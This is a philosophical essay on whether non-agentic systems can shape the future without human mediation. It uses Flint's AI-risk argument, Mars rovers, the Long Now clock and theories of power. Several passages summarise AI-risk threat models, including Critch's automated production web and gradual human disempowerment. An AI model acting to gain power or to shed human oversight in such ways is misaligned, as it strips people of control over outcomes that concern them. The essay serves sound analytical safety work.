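# Whether non-agentic systems can exert power over the future without human mediation

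## The question and the argument that raised it

Alex Flint (2021), in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, pointed out that the Curiosity rover, a robotic vehicle on Mars, can carry out a few basic functions without human intervention, but that any influence it has over the future comes from the people who collect its data and pass them on. He compared it with the Clock of the Long Now, a mechanical clock that engineers are building inside a mountain in Texas. Its makers want it to run by itself for ten thousand years, according to Garattoni and Brum in *O relógio de 10 mil anos*. In Flint's view, the clock too will influence the future only because people look at it and talk about it.

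The rover and the clock can perform at least some of their functions without people, but neither seems to have much effect on the world unless people take an interest. This may be true only of rovers and clocks, or it may hold much more widely. The question is whether a non-agentic system could exert power over the future without people mediating its effects.

An agent is a system that one can usefully describe as choosing actions, based on what it observes, to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A person looking for work is an agent, and a chess program that picks moves to win is one in a narrow way. A non-agentic system is anything else, such as a clock, a weather forecast or a tree. A market usually counts as non-agentic too, because although it contains many agents, it is far from obvious that the market itself chooses anything.

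### Flint's argument

Flint, an independent researcher, wanted to find the least that a person has to believe in order to think the development of AI worth attention. Many arguments about the dangers of AI start from claims about goal-directed machines, or about how suddenly AI will improve. He looked for an argument that would survive if those claims turned out to be wrong. It runs roughly as follows:

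1. It makes sense to attend to whatever has the greatest power over the future of life on the planet.
2. Every powerful system that people have built so far uses people as building-blocks, meaning that people are working parts of it.
3. People have also built some systems that do not use people as building-blocks, but none of these have power "in their own right".
4. AI research may soon produce systems that have power over the future and do not rely on people as building-blocks.
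5. So the development of AI deserves attention, whatever one believes about agency, goals or intelligence.

Flint calls a system powerful if a small change to it would cause a much larger change in the future of life on Earth. His examples are finance, justice, government and international cooperation. If a legislature changes a few lines in a rule of evidence, thousands of later trials may come out differently. The definition concerns how sensitive the future is to the system's design. It does not require the system to have goals, and it does not mention people.

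Flint's definition of power does not mention people, which causes some trouble. Premises 2 and 3 are logically equivalent, since saying that every powerful built system has people as building-blocks is the same as saying that no built system without them is powerful. The rover and the clock are therefore possible counterexamples to the argument rather than additional support for it, and Flint has to explain why they do not count. He does so with the phrase "in their own right", which adds a condition that his definition lacks. Suppose an engineer changes one line of the rover's software and the rover photographs a different rock. Scientists might find something remarkable in the picture, and a space agency might plan its next twenty years of missions around it. By the letter of the definition, the rover could then have power, but Flint excludes such cases because the effect passes through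 the scientists.

Premise 2 also covers only things that people have constructed. The general question is wider than the one Flint needed to answer, because it includes things like volcanoes and forests, which people did not construct but which can clearly change the future.

Rohin Shah (2021), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research that he wrote while working at DeepMind, summarized the essay as four claims: AI is plausibly the first system that could have long-term power without people as building-blocks; rapid increases in human power tend to raise existential risk; nobody has made a considered judgement about how to roll AI out; and some of the many possible countermeasures ought to help. He thought that one could quibble with the steps but that this sort of argument basically works. However, he thought it establishes only that AI risk is worth looking into, and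 that any particular line of research needs a much more specific justification. The same limit applies to the question about non-agents. To argue that it deserves attention, Flint only had to show that nobody should rule out a system without agency holding power without people.

### Three places where people can stand

Much of the difficulty goes away once one asks where exactly the people are. Relative to any system, they can stand in three places:

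- at its origin, because they designed and built it;
- in its operation or upkeep, because they are working parts of it, or because they supply and repair it and it would stop functioning without them;
- on its route, the chain of causes that leads from the system's behaviour to a later state of the world, because that chain passes through what they notice, decide or do.

Knowing that people created something does little to settle whether its effects are humanly mediated. People created every artefact, including the rover and the courts. If that were enough to make an artefact's effects humanly mediated, no artefact could have power of its own, and Flint's premise about AI would be false whatever AI systems were like.

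Flint's term "building-block" refers to operation and upkeep. He observes that if someone brought a lawsuit to a court from which all the people had vanished, nobody would serve the summons. Google's search engine is a less obvious case, because it answers each query without any employee's involvement. Flint still counts it as dependent on people, since people maintain the software, data centres, power generators and internet routers it relies on. He follows these dependencies all the way down and finds that they involve a huge number of people.

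For the rover and the clock, he locates the human mediation elsewhere. He points to the people who distribute the rover's data or discuss the clock. These people don't keep either machine running, but its influence on others passes through them. The clock is the clearer case. The philosopher Graeme A. Forbes, whom РБК-Україна's *Годинник на 10 000 років* cites, regards it as useless for practical purposes such as coordinating trains. Its remaining value is as a symbol, which has no effect unless someone interprets it.

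Keeping the two conditions apart gives four combinations:

| | People needed on the route | No people needed on the route |
|---|---|---|
| People needed inside, for operation or upkeep | The courts; Google search | A coal-fired power station that warms the climate |
| No people needed inside | The Curiosity rover (for a few basic functions); the Clock of the Long Now | ? |

The courts belong at the top left because a judgment takes effect when litigants, bailiffs and banks act on it. Google search belongs there too because a page of results changes nothing until someone reads it. The power station is not one of Flint's examples. Its staff have to keep it running, but the carbon dioxide from its chimney traps heat whether or not anybody notices. The columns sort effects rather than whole systems. The data centres that answer searches also use electricity, and the emissions from generating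 it trap heat whether or not anyone reads the results. The cell with the question mark is for a system that both keeps going and changes the future without people.

The table also exposes a weakness in Flint's treatment of the rover. The courts are in the left-hand column as well, and if an effect that passes through people does not give the rover power in its own right, it is hard to see why the courts should have any. A defender of Flint could answer that the bailiff is part of the justice system, while the scientist who reads the rover's data is not part of the rover. That is true, but it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the whole Mars programme, including its scientists and engineers, then it has human building-blocks, much like a court.

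Redrawing the system's boundary can turn a person on the route to the effect into a component of the system, or the reverse, but the effect still needs that person. This is a good reason to concentrate on the cell with the question mark, because a system belongs there only if it would keep running and still have its effect without people, wherever the boundary is drawn. It also means that Flint's premise about AI requires more than its wording states. An AI system that maintained itself but acted on the world only by giving advice would have no human components, yet it would still belong with the rover. If the standard Flint applies to the rover also applies to AI, the system must do without people on the route too.

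### Why Flint leaves agency out

Flint compares agency with fast take-off, the idea that AI will go from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time. Early writers on AI safety discussed fast take-off a great deal. Nobody refuted it, but they later concluded that a slow transition would also be worrying and stopped basing their case on a fast one. He expects the case to stop depending on agency in the same way. He thinks that understanding agency is central to solving the problem of AI safety, but that one can state the problem without referring to agency.

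Flint has also criticised what he calls the agent model more directly. He observes that some parts of the world exert an unusual amount of influence over the future, and that on Earth these are mainly about eight billion humans. The agent model is one way of describing this influence. It divides the world into an agent and an environment, with observations flowing in one direction and actions in the other, and ignores the physical details of how either is transmitted. Flint considers this a powerful abstraction, but he thinks the danger comes from its success, because people who have only one way of seeing something cannot easily tell which features belong to the thing itself and which belong to their way of seeing it.

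One of his examples is the assumption that an agent follows a fixed decision rule while the world around it changes. Humans do not work that way, since they change at every level, and machines need not either. But an engineer who mistakes this approximation for a fact about all influential systems will build machines with fixed decision rules, making the assumption true of those machines.

On this view, one should first ask which things the future depends on and only afterwards which of them are well described as agents. The order matters because some definitions of agency already have an answer built in. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and list four characteristics that increase it:

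- underspecification, meaning that the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact, meaning that its actions affect the world without a human intervening;
- goal-directedness;
- long-term planning.

If directness of impact is a mark of agency, then anything that acts on the world without people counts as somewhat more agentic for that reason alone. That makes "a non-agent with power and no human mediation" close to a contradiction, though not quite one. Chan and colleagues stress that the characteristics count most in combination, and they offer their account only for algorithmic systems, so it does not make a power station's chimney an agent. They also say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency, because their actions affect only the product in front of them. Still, the question is clearer under a definition of agency that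 does not mention people.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, come closer to such a definition. They describe agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and they propose a non-agentic system, Scientist AI, that would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. They recognize that such a system could still have influence. A prediction about an election can affect the election, so they suggest that the system make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. The influence in this example depends on voters hearing the prediction, so the forecaster belongs in the left-hand column of the table. As long as people maintain the computers it runs on, it belongs in the same cell as Google search.

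### Candidates for the empty cell

In an appendix, Flint names three kinds of system that might come to have power without human building-blocks. One is goal-directed machines, which would probably resemble agents. Another is emulations, human minds copied into computers, which would presumably be agents as much as the people they copied. The third is institutions that people gradually automate, including factories, government bureaucracies, financial systems and eventually justice systems. Flint compares these institutions to the water in which people swim, because agents would interact within them and they would not be agents themselves.

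He took this last idea from Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch imagines that technology firms develop software that can manage a company's staff more profitably than its managers do. Companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading materials, construction and utilities with each other, forming a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies. Critch tells the story three times, changing whether management or engineering is automated first and how the banks respond, with the same outcome each time. He attributes this to competitive pressure, which pushes events in the same direction no matter who carries out each step. He avoids calling the process itself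 an agent because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth.

These are invented scenarios, and they cannot show that such a web is feasible. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) support the idea better by starting from how much present institutions need people. They report that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and that for over a century around 60% of that output has gone to pay for labour. They argue that this reliance is a large part of why economies and states serve human interests as well as they do, and that AI could remove it step by step without any AI system seeking power. Flint's remark that the building-blocks of a system generally cannot influence it or shut it down is plausible for a single clerk or technician, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what people can do collectively, through strikes,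 votes and purchases. They also note that a system which depends on people collapses if it fails to support their basic needs.

Automated institutions are thus the best candidate on Flint's list for a non-agentic system in the empty cell, but the companies in Critch's web negotiate, plan and pursue something like maximum production. Each company therefore looks a good deal like an agent, even if the web does not. Such a system would have power without people, but that power would still come from agents among its parts.

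## What it means for a system to run without people

Flint says the Curiosity rover can perform a few basic functions without people. Autonomy of operation is a system's capacity to keep performing its function for some time without people doing anything. We can measure it by asking which functions would continue if everyone stopped acting, and for how long.

A refrigerator needs hardly any attention from its owner, but it would probably be warm within days if the staff of the power stations stopped work. A battery-powered wristwatch would keep ticking for a year or two, so it is more autonomous in the sense of running without people, even though it is no more sophisticated. The people who designed and built a system don't count against its autonomy, because the questions concern only what people do from now on.

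### The rovers

The rover Curiosity landed on Mars in 2012, and Perseverance, which has the same kind of power source, landed in 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built both rovers and operates them for NASA.

Nobody has to refuel either rover. Each carries a generator that turns heat from decaying plutonium into electricity with no moving parts. According to NASA's *Multi-Mission Radioisotope Thermoelectric Generator (MMRTG)* (2024), the generator produces about 110 watts at first and should still produce 72 watts after 17 years, including three years of storage before launch. Early on, Curiosity's output fell about twice as fast as the average rate in NASA's estimate. It was about 114 watts on landing and dropped by roughly 1 watt every 80 Martian days (Lakdawalla, 2018).

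This is very little electricity for a rover. Perseverance can draw 900 watts during science activities, as JPL notes, so the generator charges batteries and the rover works in bursts. Curiosity is active for about six hours a day on average. As the plutonium decays, the batteries take longer to recharge. According to JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025), engineers have responded by, among other things, having the rover transmit data while it drives and letting it shut down when it finishes its tasks ahead of schedule.

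The generator would thus last for many years if everyone stopped acting, but the rover's instructions would run out much sooner. Engineers normally send commands once per Martian day, when Earth is in the sky over the rover (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*).

About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands to its rovers because hot gas from the Sun could corrupt the radio signals. These pauses are the closest thing to a test of what the rovers can do without people. During the two-week pause of November 2023, NASA kept both rovers parked, and the rovers monitored the weather, radiation and changes on the surface. The pause that ended in January 2026 cut off communication for about three weeks, according to Behind the Black's *Communications resume with Mars* (2026).

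Even then, the rovers have instructions to follow. Before the 2021 pause, NASA explained that its engineers send each spacecraft a few weeks of simple commands. So the pauses show that a parked rover can do simple work for two or three weeks if people have prepared it, but not how much longer it could continue or what it would do if people vanished without warning.

### What the rovers can do between commands

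The rovers can do more complicated things within a single day's plan. Both carry a laser that vaporises tiny spots of rock so that an instrument can analyse their composition. The spots on Perseverance's targets are only a millimetre or two across, so the laser needs careful aiming. But scientists on Earth cannot choose a target when a rover has just driven somewhere new, because they have not yet seen pictures of the place.

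AEGIS, a program that JPL developed, chooses one for them:

1. The rover photographs its surroundings with its navigation cameras.
2. The program looks for edges in the picture and joins them into the outlines of rocks.
3. It measures properties such as each rock's size, brightness and shape, and discards rocks that are unsafe or unsuitable to target.
4. It ranks the remaining rocks against a profile of what the scientists want.
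5. The rover points its instrument at the highest-ranked rock and takes the measurement.

Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since May 2016. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that, over 2.5 kilometres of driving into unexplored terrain, the program selected the most desired material more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. A second mode corrects small pointing errors when people have chosen the target.

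AEGIS's later record is nearly as good. JPL reports a success rate of over 86% for its first four years on Curiosity, compared with less than 20% for blind targeting. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance.

These percentages measure how well the program matches preferences that people have given it. AEGIS is therefore good evidence that a rover can perform a delegated task, but weaker evidence that it could operate alone. Francis and colleagues report that over 83 Martian days, AEGIS and the human team each chose 56 of Perseverance's 112 laser targets, and the team sent the rover 48 new plans during that time. People also choose which way the camera faces. On one occasion it pointed into the sun and AEGIS found very few rocks, none of them usable, so the operators pointed it elsewhere on later drives. However, Francis and colleagues found that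 a single profile of the scientists' preferences can work for long periods and in many kinds of terrain, so it may not need updating very often.

The figures for driving are harder to interpret. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the autonomous share of driving at about 6.2% for Curiosity and about 90% for Perseverance. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) are more careful in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, writing that Perseverance's navigation system *evaluated* 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover covered in its first Martian year.

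Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) also state in *Roving on the Edge* that over 90% of Perseverance's driving has been autonomous. However, their breakdown by driving mode up to December 2025 attributes only about 75% of the distance to the mode in which the rover steers around obstacles by itself. For about 23%, it followed a path that people had sent from Earth. The higher figure may include stretches where the software mapped the terrain but did not choose the path. Either way, 75% is the safer estimate of how much the rover steers itself.

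People also decide where the rover should go. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes how engineers plan each day's activities and mark areas that the rover must stay inside or keep out of. They also step in when the software cannot handle the terrain. For two months in the spring of 2024, Perseverance could not drive autonomously because the ground was steeper than the software's limit of 16 degrees, had too many rocks, or both. Engineers dealt with this by raising some of the limits and changing parts of the software.

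In December 2025, JPL tried handing over some of the planning as well. Human planners normally study images of the terrain and mark waypoints for the rover no more than 100 metres apart. For two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, a generative AI model, one of Anthropic's Claude models, did this using orbital images and slope data. NASA describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving rovers. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers tested them on a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. The model did a job that people do on Earth, which could reduce the number of people a rover needs. But the rover still had to receive its route from Earth, so the experiment did not extend the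 time it could run alone.

### The clock

The Clock of the Long Now does much less than a rover, but its makers want it to last far longer. In the Long Now Foundation's design, temperature differences between day and night power its timekeeping, and sunlight at noon corrects the clock when it drifts.

The clock is supposed to keep time for ten thousand years without people, but visitors have to wind its chimes and display. Until somebody does, the dials keep showing the time of the last visit.

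Engineers have watched rovers work for weeks without new commands, but the clock's ten thousand years is only a design goal. Nobody can wait that long to check it, though engineers can test the materials and bearings for wear.

### Tracing what a system depends on

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint judges Google's search engine by its "transitive closure of dependencies". This is everything the search engine needs to keep working, plus everything those things need, and so on until there is nothing new to add.

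In symbols, let *S*₀ contain only the system, and let *N*(*S*) be everything that the members of a set *S* directly need. Each round produces a larger set:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ *N*(*S*ₖ)

The procedure ends when *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ. If the final set contains any people, the system depends on people, however many steps away they are. For example, Google's search engine needs data centres, which need electricity, which needs power stations. The power stations need fuel deliveries and operators, so by the fourth round the set includes people who don't work for Google.

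The same procedure applies to a rover whose function is to explore Mars. It needs planners to write a new plan every day or so. The plan travels through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of antennas, which needs technicians and electricity. Data come back through spacecraft orbiting Mars, which have their own operators. The team that handles Perseverance's driving, robotic arm and sampling has had up to 60 engineers at a time, according to Maimone and colleagues. When wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, the mission suspended operations for twelve days. Engineers also produced 13 small patches to repair Curiosity's software in its first ten years.

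The rover therefore fails the same test as Google. Flint finds a contrast between them because he considers only a few basic functions of the rover but everything that Google needs to maintain its power. Google also runs without people, though only for a short time, if answering one query counts as a function, and the rover needs people almost every day if it has to keep exploring. A fair comparison must hold both systems to the same standard by naming a function and a period of time for each.

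The procedure can also miss people who could substitute for one another. Suppose a data centre has two technicians, either of whom could repair it alone. Neither is strictly necessary, because the other could do the work. A list of strictly necessary things would therefore leave out both, even though the data centre would eventually fail without them. Asking what would happen if *everyone* stopped acting avoids this problem because it removes all the substitutes at once. Flint's procedure is still useful for finding where the people are, but the question about everyone stopping is a better test of whether the system can run without them.

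### Doing a task and maintaining oneself

Engineers who call a rover autonomous and biologists who call a cell autonomous mean different things. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: A Review and a Reappraisal*, separated two meanings that researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike systems that people build, had been using side by side:

- Behavioural autonomy is the ability to act in an environment without outside control. Robots and animals can both have it, to different degrees.
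- Constitutive autonomy is the ability of a system to produce and maintain itself.

A bacterium has constitutive autonomy. It takes in nutrients and uses them to build its membrane and enzymes, including the enzymes that do the building. It can usually replace parts that break down.

Neither the rovers nor the clock can do this. When some of the memory in one of Perseverance's computers became unreliable, Maimone and colleagues ran tests that found at least 46 faulty bits, and they wrote software to keep programs from using them. The rover could not have written that software or made new memory. Curiosity's wheels have punctures, and engineers can only slow the damage by changing how it drives. The clock's makers rely on durable materials, which delay wear but do not replace worn parts.

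A machine of this kind starts with a fixed stock of parts and uses it up, though this may take a long time. JPL's engineers have concluded that nearly all of Perseverance's subsystems can operate until at least 2031, and the clock's parts are supposed to survive for millennia. But without people, the machine stops when an essential part fails and there is no spare.

Constitutive autonomy does not determine whether a system can run without people. Maize grows, heals and produces seed, so it has constitutive autonomy. Yet its kernels stay attached to the cob inside a husk, and the crop would soon die out if farmers stopped planting it. The clock cannot repair anything, but if its design works, it will keep time for thousands of years after the last person has left. A system's ability to maintain itself helps explain how long it lasts, but to judge whether it depends on people, one has to ask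 what would happen if everyone stopped acting.

How long a system can run without people does not determine what it changes outside itself. A rover that could measure the Martian weather for a thousand years without any commands would be far more autonomous than Curiosity or Perseverance, but its main product would be measurements in its own memory. A coal-fired power station would shut down soon after its staff left, but its past emissions would go on warming the climate.

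## What it means to have power over the future

Some philosophers think that only a being with a mind can have power. If they are right, no non-agentic system has any, and there is no need to examine examples such as rovers, clocks or power stations. Under other definitions, a non-agentic system might have power, but these definitions differ on what power is.

### Definitions that only agents satisfy

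The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave one of the strictest accounts of power in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). In the first essay, which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English as *Active Power in General* (2004), Reid says that nobody can define power in terms of simpler ideas, and that one can only describe it through its relation to an effect and to the will to produce that effect. For Reid, a being has active power if it can do certain things when it wills to do them.

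Reid's argument that this requires a mind runs roughly as follows:

1. We never observe power in the outside world. We only see one event follow another.
2. The one exercise of power we know from the inside is our own, when we decide to move our bodies or direct our thoughts.
3. In our own case, we can exercise this power only by willing something.
4. A power that its owner could never exercise is not a power.
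5. So a being without a will, and without the understanding that willing requires, has no active power.

He adds that the power to produce an effect includes the power not to produce it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* explains that it must really be up to the agent which happens. A seated person has the power to walk, because they could get up. But they do not have power over their heartbeat in this sense, because they cannot control it at will.

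For Reid, a cause in the strict sense is something that produces a change by exercising its own power. He doesn't think everyday statements such as "the wind blows" and "fire burns" count against this, since people also say the sun rises, even when they know better. In one of his examples, a sailor concludes that a magnet moves a compass needle, because the needle moves when he holds the magnet near it and the effect stops when he takes the magnet away. Reid accepts that this is all anyone needs to know for practical purposes, but he denies that the magnet is a cause in the strict sense.

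The weak point in Reid's argument is its move from how we learn about power to what can have it. People presumably learned about warmth from their own skin, but a stove can be warm without feeling anything. Reid is fairly cautious. He calls his conclusion "most probable", and he remarks that anyone who thinks a thing without a will can have power must have a fundamentally different notion of power from his, which leaves room for such a notion.

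Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as "the production of intended effects". This requires an intention, so it excludes side effects, but it does not require that the agent could have done otherwise. If a company burns coal to sell electricity, the sales are an exercise of its power, but the resulting warming is not. Russell's definition therefore leaves out much of what people have done to the future, as well as everything done by things without intentions.

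Both definitions rule out power in non-agentic systems, but only because of what the word is taken to mean. The carbon dioxide from the power station warms the climate whether or not the station counts as having power. Reid's definition also excludes some agents, such as chess programs, which have no will in his sense, and even animals, which he thinks lack self-control because they have to follow their strongest impulse.

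### Constraints that nobody intended

Social theorists have a practical reason to consider a wider notion of power, because many people live under constraints that nobody planned. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (2008), the political scientist Clarissa Hayward and the sociologist Steven Lukes debate whether such constraints are a form of power.

Their main example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing for poor and Black people in older American cities. Identifiable people, such as landlords who discriminate and officials who forbid apartment buildings in wealthy suburbs, cause some of it, but much of it has no obvious culprit. Over the twentieth century, industry left these cities, and many white middle-class families moved to the suburbs, which offered good public services and relatively low taxes. This eroded the cities' tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving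 from the rural South and needed homes. Most of the families who left meant no harm to the people who stayed.

Lukes thinks only agents have power, but he is less strict than Russell because he counts unintended effects and failures to act. An official who could relieve the housing shortage but never notices it has power over the people who need homes. Lukes ties power to agents because one purpose of locating it is to find out who is responsible for an outcome. Like Reid, he holds that agents have power only when they could act otherwise. If structures leave them no alternative, they are powerless and merely pass on the constraints.

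Lukes also worries that officials will escape responsibility by blaming the system. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the Defense Secretary said that under the Constitution, state and local officials were responsible for responding first. A Michigan sheriff sent food, water and a rescue team even though his governor had asked him to wait for formal requests. Lukes uses the contrast to show that people who feel bound by a structure may have more choice than they admit.

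Hayward thinks that students of power should look for constraints on freedom that are significant, unequal and possible to remedy, whether or not anyone is to blame for them. In many American suburbs, for example, residents can decide what may be built and spend their taxes only on themselves. These arrangements limit where poor people can live, and people could change them. Blaming individual officials may not help much, because those who keep out apartment buildings answer to voters who already live in the suburb and have to compete with neighbouring suburbs for investment and wealthy residents.

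Lukes does not deny any of this, but he replies that one can study and fight unjust constraints without calling them power, which seems right. He and Hayward also agree that people can have a political responsibility to help change an outcome even if they are not at fault. Their remaining dispute is partly about what to call power. But Bates (2010) argues in *Re-structuring Power* that there is also a substantive problem, because neither of them fully explains how power can exist in both structures and agents.

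If Hayward is right, power can exist that no agent intends or controls, but it still depends on people. She stresses that the constraints she means are social in origin, and they consist largely of what people do and the rules they follow. A flood that destroyed the same homes would limit people's freedom just as severely, but it would not be the sort of constraint her theory is about.

Following the philosopher Peter Morriss, Lukes holds that people need concepts of power to judge what they and others can bring about, whom to hold responsible, and how much freedom a society gives its citizens. The question of what the future of life depends on is mostly about the first of these. Blame matters little here, so the definition doesn't have to mention a mind. It does have to distinguish between a pebble and a government, which is difficult. "Power over the future" could mean at least three things,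 each a stronger claim about a system than the last.

### Effect

A system affects the future if the future would have been different without it. The sailor uses this test when he concludes that the magnet moved the needle because the needle would not have moved without the magnet.

Almost everything affects the future if every detail of the future counts. Removing a pebble from a beach slightly changes how the next wave breaks, and so changes the exact positions of the grains of sand. But it probably makes no difference to whether the beach will still exist in a hundred years. A claim that something affects the future therefore needs to specify which features of the future it concerns.

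An account of a system's effect on the future also needs to specify what would have happened without the system. If a coal-fired power station had never opened and another had burned more coal to meet the demand, the climate might have warmed by nearly the same amount. In that case, the first station has only a small effect on the climate, even though the carbon dioxide it emits traps heat. A system's effect is how much the outcome depends on it, which may be much less than what the system physically does.

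Non-agentic systems clearly have effects on the future. But this is a very weak claim, because it is just as true of the pebble.

### Leverage

One can write Flint's definition of power in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* as a ratio:

leverage = size of the change in the future ÷ size of the change in the system

A system is powerful in his sense if its leverage is much greater than 1. He does not explain how to measure the two sizes, and a few altered words in a law and several thousand altered verdicts have no obvious common unit. That hardly matters in cases like this one, because the verdicts are clearly the larger change.

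Billiard balls are a more serious problem. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, considers a table on which several balls are bouncing around. If he reached in and moved one of them a few inches, they would probably all come to rest somewhere else. Much smaller shifts can have the same result. The balls are round, so a slight difference in where two of them touch changes the angle at which they separate, and the gap between the old path and the new one widens as they roll. Suppose each collision makes the difference ten times larger. A shift of a thousandth of a millimetre then grows to ten centimetres after five collisions:

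0.001 mm × 10⁵ = 100 mm

That is a leverage of 100,000, and a few more collisions would increase it. The weather is also chaotic, and given enough time, a small disturbance in the air can change the path of a storm. Lives depend on where storms go, so it would not be enough for Flint to reply that the future of life does not depend on where billiard balls stop. If sensitivity were sufficient for power, almost any puff of wind would be powerful, and nearly everything that has an effect would have leverage.

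A natural fix is to require that the change be predictable. A legislature that relaxes a rule of evidence can roughly predict how verdicts will change, but nobody can predict which tiny shift of a billiard ball would make another ball stop in the middle of the table after ten collisions.

Requiring predictability keeps chaotic systems from counting as powerful, but it makes power depend on who is predicting. If each collision makes errors ten times larger, a person who can measure the balls' positions ten times more accurately can predict about one more collision. It would be odd for a billiard table to become more powerful because someone measured it more accurately. The requirement also makes the definition depend on a mind, which it was supposed to avoid.

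One can avoid this with a test that depends on the system rather than on what an observer knows. A system has leverage if making the same small change many times, from slightly different starting conditions, changes the future in much the same way each time. Relaxing a rule of evidence passes this test, because the relaxed rule will tend to let in more evidence whichever cases come to court. Moving a billiard ball one millimetre to the left fails, because the balls end up in a different arrangement each time. Somebody still has to decide how much the starting conditions should vary.

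The repaired definition leaves out some important events. A chance accident that kills a king might change the next three centuries, but it has little leverage in the repaired sense because those changes depend on countless other details. This omission is acceptable as long as leverage is not confused with importance.

A more important limitation is that leverage describes what would happen if something changed the system. A boulder balanced above a village has plenty of leverage, because a small push would reliably destroy the village, but the boulder does nothing on its own. Its leverage is useful to whoever might push it. Flint wanted to know what deserves attention, and the boulder does deserve it. But finding out whether a system exerts power itself also requires looking at what it does when nobody changes it.

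### Steering

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines optimization without assuming that an agent is doing it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimization by its result, in which part of the world ends up in a state that an agent ranks highly and that would be unlikely to arise by itself. Flint instead considers how the whole system, including both the thing that changes and whatever is changing it, behaves over time.

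He uses the following terms:

- A configuration is one way in which the parts of the system could be arranged.
- The target set contains the configurations that the system tends to move towards.
- The basin of attraction is a larger set of configurations, and the system tends to reach the target set from any of them.
- A perturbation is a disturbance that changes the configuration while the system is running.

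A system steers if it is an optimizing system, meaning that it tends to move from anywhere in its basin of attraction into a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite perturbations.

A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* pointed out that the definition's clause about perturbations is redundant. The basin consists of all the configurations from which the system reaches the target, so a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin cannot prevent it from getting there. Mathematicians call such a target set an attractor. The reviewer is right, but the definition still holds. A system's robustness then depends on how far, and in how many directions, one can push it before it leaves the basin.

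Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It looks for the number *x* that makes (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step, it calculates the slope of this function at its current estimate and moves a little way downhill:

new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

If the program starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program repeats this step until the estimate is very close to 1.41421. Suppose someone changes the estimate to 5 while the program is running. The slope there is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, and the program eventually returns to the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote one of its important variables.

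Flint slightly overstates the case when he says that the program can start from any number. If it starts at −1, it will find the negative root, −1.41421. If it starts at exactly 0, the slope is zero and it stops immediately. If it starts at 100, each step overshoots so badly that the estimates get further away. The basin for the positive root is still very large compared with a single number, since it includes everything from 0.1 to 15. Flint himself stresses that every basin has limits, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its basin.

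### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Steering is a matter of degree, and Flint compares systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of perturbation a system can withstand, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that steers and a part that is steered. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change can make the system steer towards a different target while working as well as before.

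A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone moves or pushes it on the way. But it is not very robust, because putting a barrier across the slope or reshaping the ball into a cube would stop it. It is not retargetable either, since no microscopic change would make it roll to a different place.

A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could, if it is good enough, lift the ball over a barrier and solve other problems that gravity alone could not. The system with the robot is also clearly dual, because one part, the robot, steers another, the ball. However, the robot introduces new weaknesses. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, whereas hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. A different tiny change might reverse the robot's goal, so that it carries the ball to the highest point with the same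 skill.

Retargetability is thus a special kind of leverage. Moving the ball makes little difference to where it ends up, but changing a few bits in the robot's memory makes a large and reliable difference. A robust system withstands most changes, but if it is also retargetable, changing a few particular parts redirects it. Finding those parts would help anyone who wants to influence the system.

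Flint also considers a harder case, a region a hundred metres across in each direction that contains soil, air and one tree. The basin includes every configuration with a living tree, from a seed in the ground to a full-grown tree. The target set contains the many configurations in which the tree has reached its maximum size. If someone moves the soil around or removes a branch, the tree will probably grow into a different shape, but it will still grow. Flint says it would even recover from being cut at the base of the trunk, which is true of many species but not all.

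The tree has no separate part that does the steering. Even its DNA, a plausible candidate because it stays much the same throughout the tree's life, does nothing without the rest of the cell, which needs the roots and leaves to supply it. Flint thinks the question of which part is really responsible may have no answer. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

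He classes the tree as intermediate in retargetability because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all of its cells at once. That is true of a grown tree, but every tree that grows from seed starts as a single fertilised cell, and all the others inherit any change to that cell's DNA. A tree is therefore much easier to retarget at the beginning of its life.

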